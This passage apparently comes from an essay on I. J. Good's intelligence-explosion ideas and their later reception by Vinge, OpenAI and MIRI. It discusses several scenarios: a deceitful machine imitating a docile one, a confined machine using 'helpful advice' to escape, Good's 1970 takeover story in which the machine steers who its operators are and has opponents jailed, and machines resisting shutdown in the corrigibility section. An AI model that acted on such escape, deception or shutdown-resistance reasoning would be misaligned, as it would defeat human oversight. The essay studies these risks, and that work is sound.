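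Subassemblies loosely resemble the way a language model works, since the model generates each word based on the words before it. But the model can refer back to the earlier text itself, often hundreds of thousands of words of it, rather than relying on fading traces. Good, by contrast, thought a span of about twenty assemblies was essential and that a machine might manage somewhat more.

Good was most confident about the hardware. He wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and ordinary processors did not reach a billion until 2000.

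Good was too pessimistic about funding. The £100 million he thought might be hard to raise is roughly $3 billion today, or a little over 1% of the AI research spending that El Louadi projected for 2025 alone. Good feared that funders would want to see the machine first, but he thought that impressive work by people and computers together, by about 1980, might persuade them to give large grants. Something similar happened decades later, when investors funded larger systems because smaller ones were already useful.

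### Good and Stanley Kubrick

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which the director Stanley Kubrick wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, is about a mission to Jupiter whose computer, HAL 9000, turns on the crew. Good did have a connection with the film, but some accounts claim more than the evidence supports.

The best-documented part of Good's advice is an interview. Kubrick wanted to open the film with scientists discussing life on other worlds, so that audiences would take the subject seriously. Hunt (2006) writes in *Are We Alone?* that Kubrick sent Roger Caras around the world with a 35mm camera to interview them. Barnes (2005), in *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*, dates the interviews to 1966 and counts 21 of them, including Good's. Good suggested that the next stage of human evolution might be telepathy, and that computers might have personality traits.

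None of this reached the screen. Kubrick's assistant Anthony Frewin told Barnes that the film had become too long. Kubrick dropped the prologue after the first screening for studio executives, according to a 1970 making-of book edited by Jerome Agel and partly reproduced on the website Scraps from the Loft. Frewin later searched for the footage without success, but found the transcripts and published them in 2005. Poole (2018), in *The Myth of Progress*, places the originals in the Kubrick Archive in London.

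Agel's selection leaves out Good's interview but includes that of the physicist Gerald Feinberg, who hoped that a superintelligent machine would not literally be "mankind's last invention". So an idea very like Good's had come up in the interviews. Feinberg was not too worried, because he thought machines would have only the motives people gave them.

Accounts of what else Good did for Kubrick are brief and don't quite agree. The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* says only that Kubrick "called on him" and that Good "must have seemed the obvious man", which is the obituarist's guess. The Los Angeles Times (2009) says Good advised on the film's science, while The Telegraph's *Professor Jack Good* says he advised on the computer itself. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went briefly to Hollywood in 1967. That is a little odd, because Kubrick made most of the film near London and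 Good lived in England until that summer. Good may have made a separate trip, or the story may be a garbled version of the interview.

According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, Clarke used the names of Good and the American AI researcher Marvin Minsky in the novel to explain how HAL can think. In the story, they show in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically, which fits Good's 1965 paper. This tribute doesn't show that Good helped to invent HAL, and neither does his election to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences in 1995, 27 years after the film came out.

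The library blog at Virginia Tech goes further and says that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good". As "presumably" signals, this is an inference. The film project began in 1964, and Good's paper and interview came early enough to influence it, but the timing shows only that influence was possible. In the record of what Good told Kubrick's team, the remark about computers with personalities comes closest to HAL. Good stood by that remark in 2005, when he complained to Barnes that his Windows 98 computer "tells lies and often forces me to shut down improperly".

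## Keeping the machine under control: Good's later fears, Vinge and MIRI

The 1965 paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Two pages later Good adds that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". On this account, people have to build the machine soon to survive, but they will not know how to control it until it tells them.

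Many readers have seen the famous paragraph without the condition. Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence just before it. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the condition. Good was partly to blame, because his paper's conclusion repeats the claim about the last invention without the condition.

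It is unclear what the machine was supposed to save people from. Barrat suggests the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. In a 1962 essay that Barrat quotes, Good thought the machines would need to give political and economic advice to compensate for problems they had caused, such as overpopulation once they had eliminated disease, and unemployment once they had designed cheap robots. Those problems are no reason to hurry, since people could avoid them by not building the machines. The case for building early has to rest on some other danger, presumably nuclear war.

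### What the condition requires

For Good's condition to work, the machine must know how people could control it and tell them the truth. People must be able to follow its advice, and that advice must also work on the machines that the first one designs, or the intelligence explosion will soon make it useless.

The hard part is knowing whether the machine is telling the truth. People can trust a docile machine's advice, but a machine that isn't docile may give advice that looks exactly the same in order to get free. Good's weight of evidence shows how little people would learn by listening. Suppose a docile machine gives sensible-looking advice 99% of the time and a deceitful one 95% of the time. One sensible answer then adds log₁₀ (0.99/0.95), or about 0.018, in favour of docility. It would take 56 independent sensible answers to turn even odds into 10 to 1, and a machine following a plan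 would not give independent answers. If a deceitful machine imitates a docile one perfectly, its answers add no evidence.

The condition still has some use. People design only the first machine, so their own efforts matter most there, and a docile first machine could help keep its successors docile. But people would have to make the first one docile without its help. The paper's closest thing to a method is a human instructor, who can reward only behaviour that looks docile.

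### Control in stages

One reply is that people could learn to control a weak machine whose work they can check, use it to help check a slightly stronger one, and so on. This would avoid the circle in Good's condition, because people would never have to rely on a new machine's own assurance that it is docile. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a similar approach. The company wants to learn from releasing systems step by step, and it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable.

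But every stage has to pass control on intact. If each has a 99% chance of doing so, fifty in a row have only a 61% chance. This estimate is too pessimistic if people notice failures and go back a stage, but going back takes time, and in the fastest case in the table of Good's explosion above, the tenth round lasts about 17 hours.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that many trends in AI behaviour would reverse, perhaps suddenly, once the systems were capable enough. This could happen because a machine too weak to get away with disobedience has a reason to obey, whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about a stronger machine. Building up control in stages still seems a better plan than asking an ultraintelligent machine for instructions, but it needs slow progress and visible failures, and an intelligence explosion might provide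 neither.

### Good's warnings of 1970 and 1982

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He thought even a small chance that it would come soon was reason enough to start preparing. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

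In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good explained why people could not simply switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprison or execute them.

For most of this story the machine breaks no rules and only gives advice, which people take because each suggestion is reasonable by itself. In 1965 Good had expected people to keep control by taking the machine's advice, but here taking its advice is how they lose control. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because this machine has made sure that people can't remove it the way voters can remove a politician.

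Good also considered a world in which machines had completely replaced people. If machines cannot be conscious, it would be a "zombie world", busy and complicated but with no conscious being to take an interest in it. Good gave this world a value of zero and ranked it above societies where most people live in misery, which he gave a negative value. The ranking is consistent, but being better than a miserable society is a low standard, and a world with zero value would still be an enormous loss compared with a future in which people live well.

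In *Ethical Machines* (1982), Good asked how to give a machine ethics. Philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions in 2,500 years, so engineers might have to wait a long time for answers. In lines quoted by lukeprog, Good wrote that one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. This has the same flaw as the docility condition, but it is worse here because people have no agreed way to check an answer in ethics, whereas they can often check a proof they could never have found. A machine with bad values might also argue for them persuasively.

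### The 1998 note

Good's gloomiest statement is known only because Barrat went to Blacksburg, Virginia, after Good's death to talk to his friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, remembered that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. On Barrat's last day there, she remembered that this was in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Good sent in one written in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Pendleton gave Barrat a copy.

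In it, Good quoted the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and added that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". His reason was that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he thought people were lemmings.

Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is too strong. Good had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, said in 1965 that the machine's value could be positive or negative, and described a takeover in some detail in 1970. He later came to think a bad outcome was more likely, but he gave no probability in the note, although he had spent his career attaching probabilities to beliefs.

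Good's view may have changed partly because the prospects without the machine had improved. For survival, building it early makes sense only if people are more likely to survive with it than without it. Someone who expected a nuclear war might have put the chance of survival at 50% with the machine and 20% without it, and been in a hurry to build it. If the end of the Cold War raised the chance without it to 90%, the same 50% would be a reason to wait. Good's mention of the Cold War fits this explanation, though the word "extinction" suggests that he had also lowered his estimate of the chance of survival with the machine.

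The note is fairly strong evidence of what Good believed in 1998, because he wrote it for an official occasion and Pendleton recalled his change of mind before she produced the document. Its argument is very thin. Competition might explain why nobody stops the machines from taking over, but Good did not explain why machines that had taken over would kill people or let them die out.

### Competition and agreed limits

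According to lukeprog, the writer Cade argued in 1966 that a nation led by an ultraintelligent machine would quickly dominate the world, so somebody was bound to build one. In 1970 Good was more hopeful about relations between countries, and mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" based on computerised international cooperation.

The argument that nobody can stop needs some care. If every country were certain that the machine would kill everyone, winning the race would be worthless and there would be no reason to run. Suppose instead that two countries could each build it. Coming first is worth 100, coming second costs 50, and if the machine escapes control each country loses 1,000. Let d be the chance of an escape, and suppose it is the same whether one country builds or both do. If the rival holds back, building pays only if

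100(1 − d) − 1,000d > 0

which means that d must be below about 9%. But if the rival is building anyway, joining in turns a certain second place into an even chance of first, and that pays at any d short of 100%. So if d is 20%, neither country wants to start the race and neither wants to stay out of one. The figures are invented, but the pattern is common. Good's claim that people cannot prevent a takeover then depends on whether each side can be sure that the other has stopped.

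By 2026 people inside the AI companies were describing much the same trap. Unlike Good's lemmings, which presumably do not see the cliff, they saw the danger but kept racing. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow by themselves, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes.

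On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a way to slow AI development in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards before each increase in capability. This reverses the order in Good's condition, since the labs would have to work out how to control a more capable machine before they built it.

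The proposal addresses only part of Good's fear, because he blamed competition between countries and an agreement between labs does not bind countries. OpenAI itself notes that the most capable systems matter increasingly to countries' security. The labs would also need a reliable way to measure a system's capability, because a lab has no reason to stop at a limit that its rivals can secretly exceed.

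### Vinge's complaint

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had already concluded by 1993 that the race to build superhuman intelligence could not be stopped. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. The essay did much to make "singularity" the usual word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Vinge expected that arrival between 2005 and 2030, a period with four years remaining.

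Vinge quoted Good's paragraph, including the docility condition, along with the forecast for the twentieth century. He thought Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

The comparison with rabbits proves less than it seems to. Rabbits did not design people or influence what people want, whereas engineers will have at least some influence on the first machine. It is also possible to serve someone less clever than oneself, as good doctors often do.

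Vinge has a better argument about confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or built-in rules so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters. Over the years, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Good's 1970 machine, whose operators are elderly and well paid, escapes in the same way.

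Vinge argues that built-in rules fail for a different reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, and competition would favour the dangerous version. The strength of this objection depends on how much the rules reduce the machine's ability. If the safe machine were only 1% less able, many buyers would probably accept that in exchange for a machine that followed instructions.

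Vinge proposed instead to make people more intelligent by joining them more closely to computers. He suggested, for example, letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Good had similarly expected in 1965 that close partnerships between people and computers would perform the best intellectual feats until an ultraintelligent machine arrived. Such partnerships may not last, judging by chess, where programs became so strong that a human partner now adds very little.

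If people can't control an ultraintelligent machine, they may have to hope that it treats them kindly. Vinge credits Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which is roughly to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. In 1965 Good had wondered whether machines could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent one when it became obsolete. Vinge thought the rule wonderful but admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. A machine with nothing to fear from people would have no selfish reason to treat them well, even if they had followed the rule themselves.

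### From docility to goals

The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the explosion its main concern. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues begin *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Good's 1965 argument and say that the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In their summary the machines make themselves smarter, whereas Good's machine designs other machines and improves itself only as a fallback if it refuses to design them. A machine that builds a separate successor has the same control problem as people do, because the successor may not share its aims.

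In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that vastly superhuman AI might well follow through an intelligence explosion. An uncontrolled explosion, they argued, could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits. They thought control depended mainly on the machine's goals. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources, so it can be dangerous to people without being hostile to them.

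Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which lukeprog includes in the timeline, shows why obedience may not be enough. Its machines have orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The orders leave out most of what people care about, and the machines carry them out by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, considered how fast the explosion would be, which depends on returns to research. Speed matters for control because a slow explosion leaves time to correct a machine with the wrong goals. Part of his evidence came from human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people can do far more, which suggests that returns to better brains did not fall off steeply. This is a reasonable point,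 but it is one case, and much of the human advantage comes from knowledge that people pass on to one another. Yudkowsky did not think the evidence settled the matter and asked for mathematical models that researchers could test against history.

MIRI also returned to something like docility. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two others, examines how to build a machine that does not resist when people correct it or switch it off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. The paper considers compensating the machine so that it expects to do equally well by its own standards whether or not anyone presses the switch. But then it has no reason to keep the switch working, or to build one into the machines it designs. That flaw rules this approach out for Good's intelligence explosion, which consists of machines designed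 by other machines.

It is hard to say how much of this came from Good. Vinge's essay lists Good among the people who saw the singularity coming, but it bases its own forecast on trends in computer hardware, so it shows only that Vinge knew the 1965 paper. The institute's debt to Good is clearer, since it used his term to state its purpose. Its debt to the 1970 paper is less clear. The institute looks very like the association that Good wanted, but people around it were still trying to get a copy of the paper in 2012, twelve years after the institute began. lukeprog, who ran the institute at the time, remarked that the search through the early literature had not turned up any good ideas he hadn't already met elsewhere. Good therefore seems to have written about switching machines off and watching their motivation before the institute did, and the institute seems to have discovered that work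 late.

By 2025 MIRI had largely stopped expecting researchers to solve the problem in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. MIRI researchers have since proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict large training runs and ban dangerous research until AI development can go ahead safely. Since neither country would trust the other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for. People could keep today's safer systems. The plan is far stricter than OpenAI's, and it addresses the international competition that Good thought nobody could overcome.
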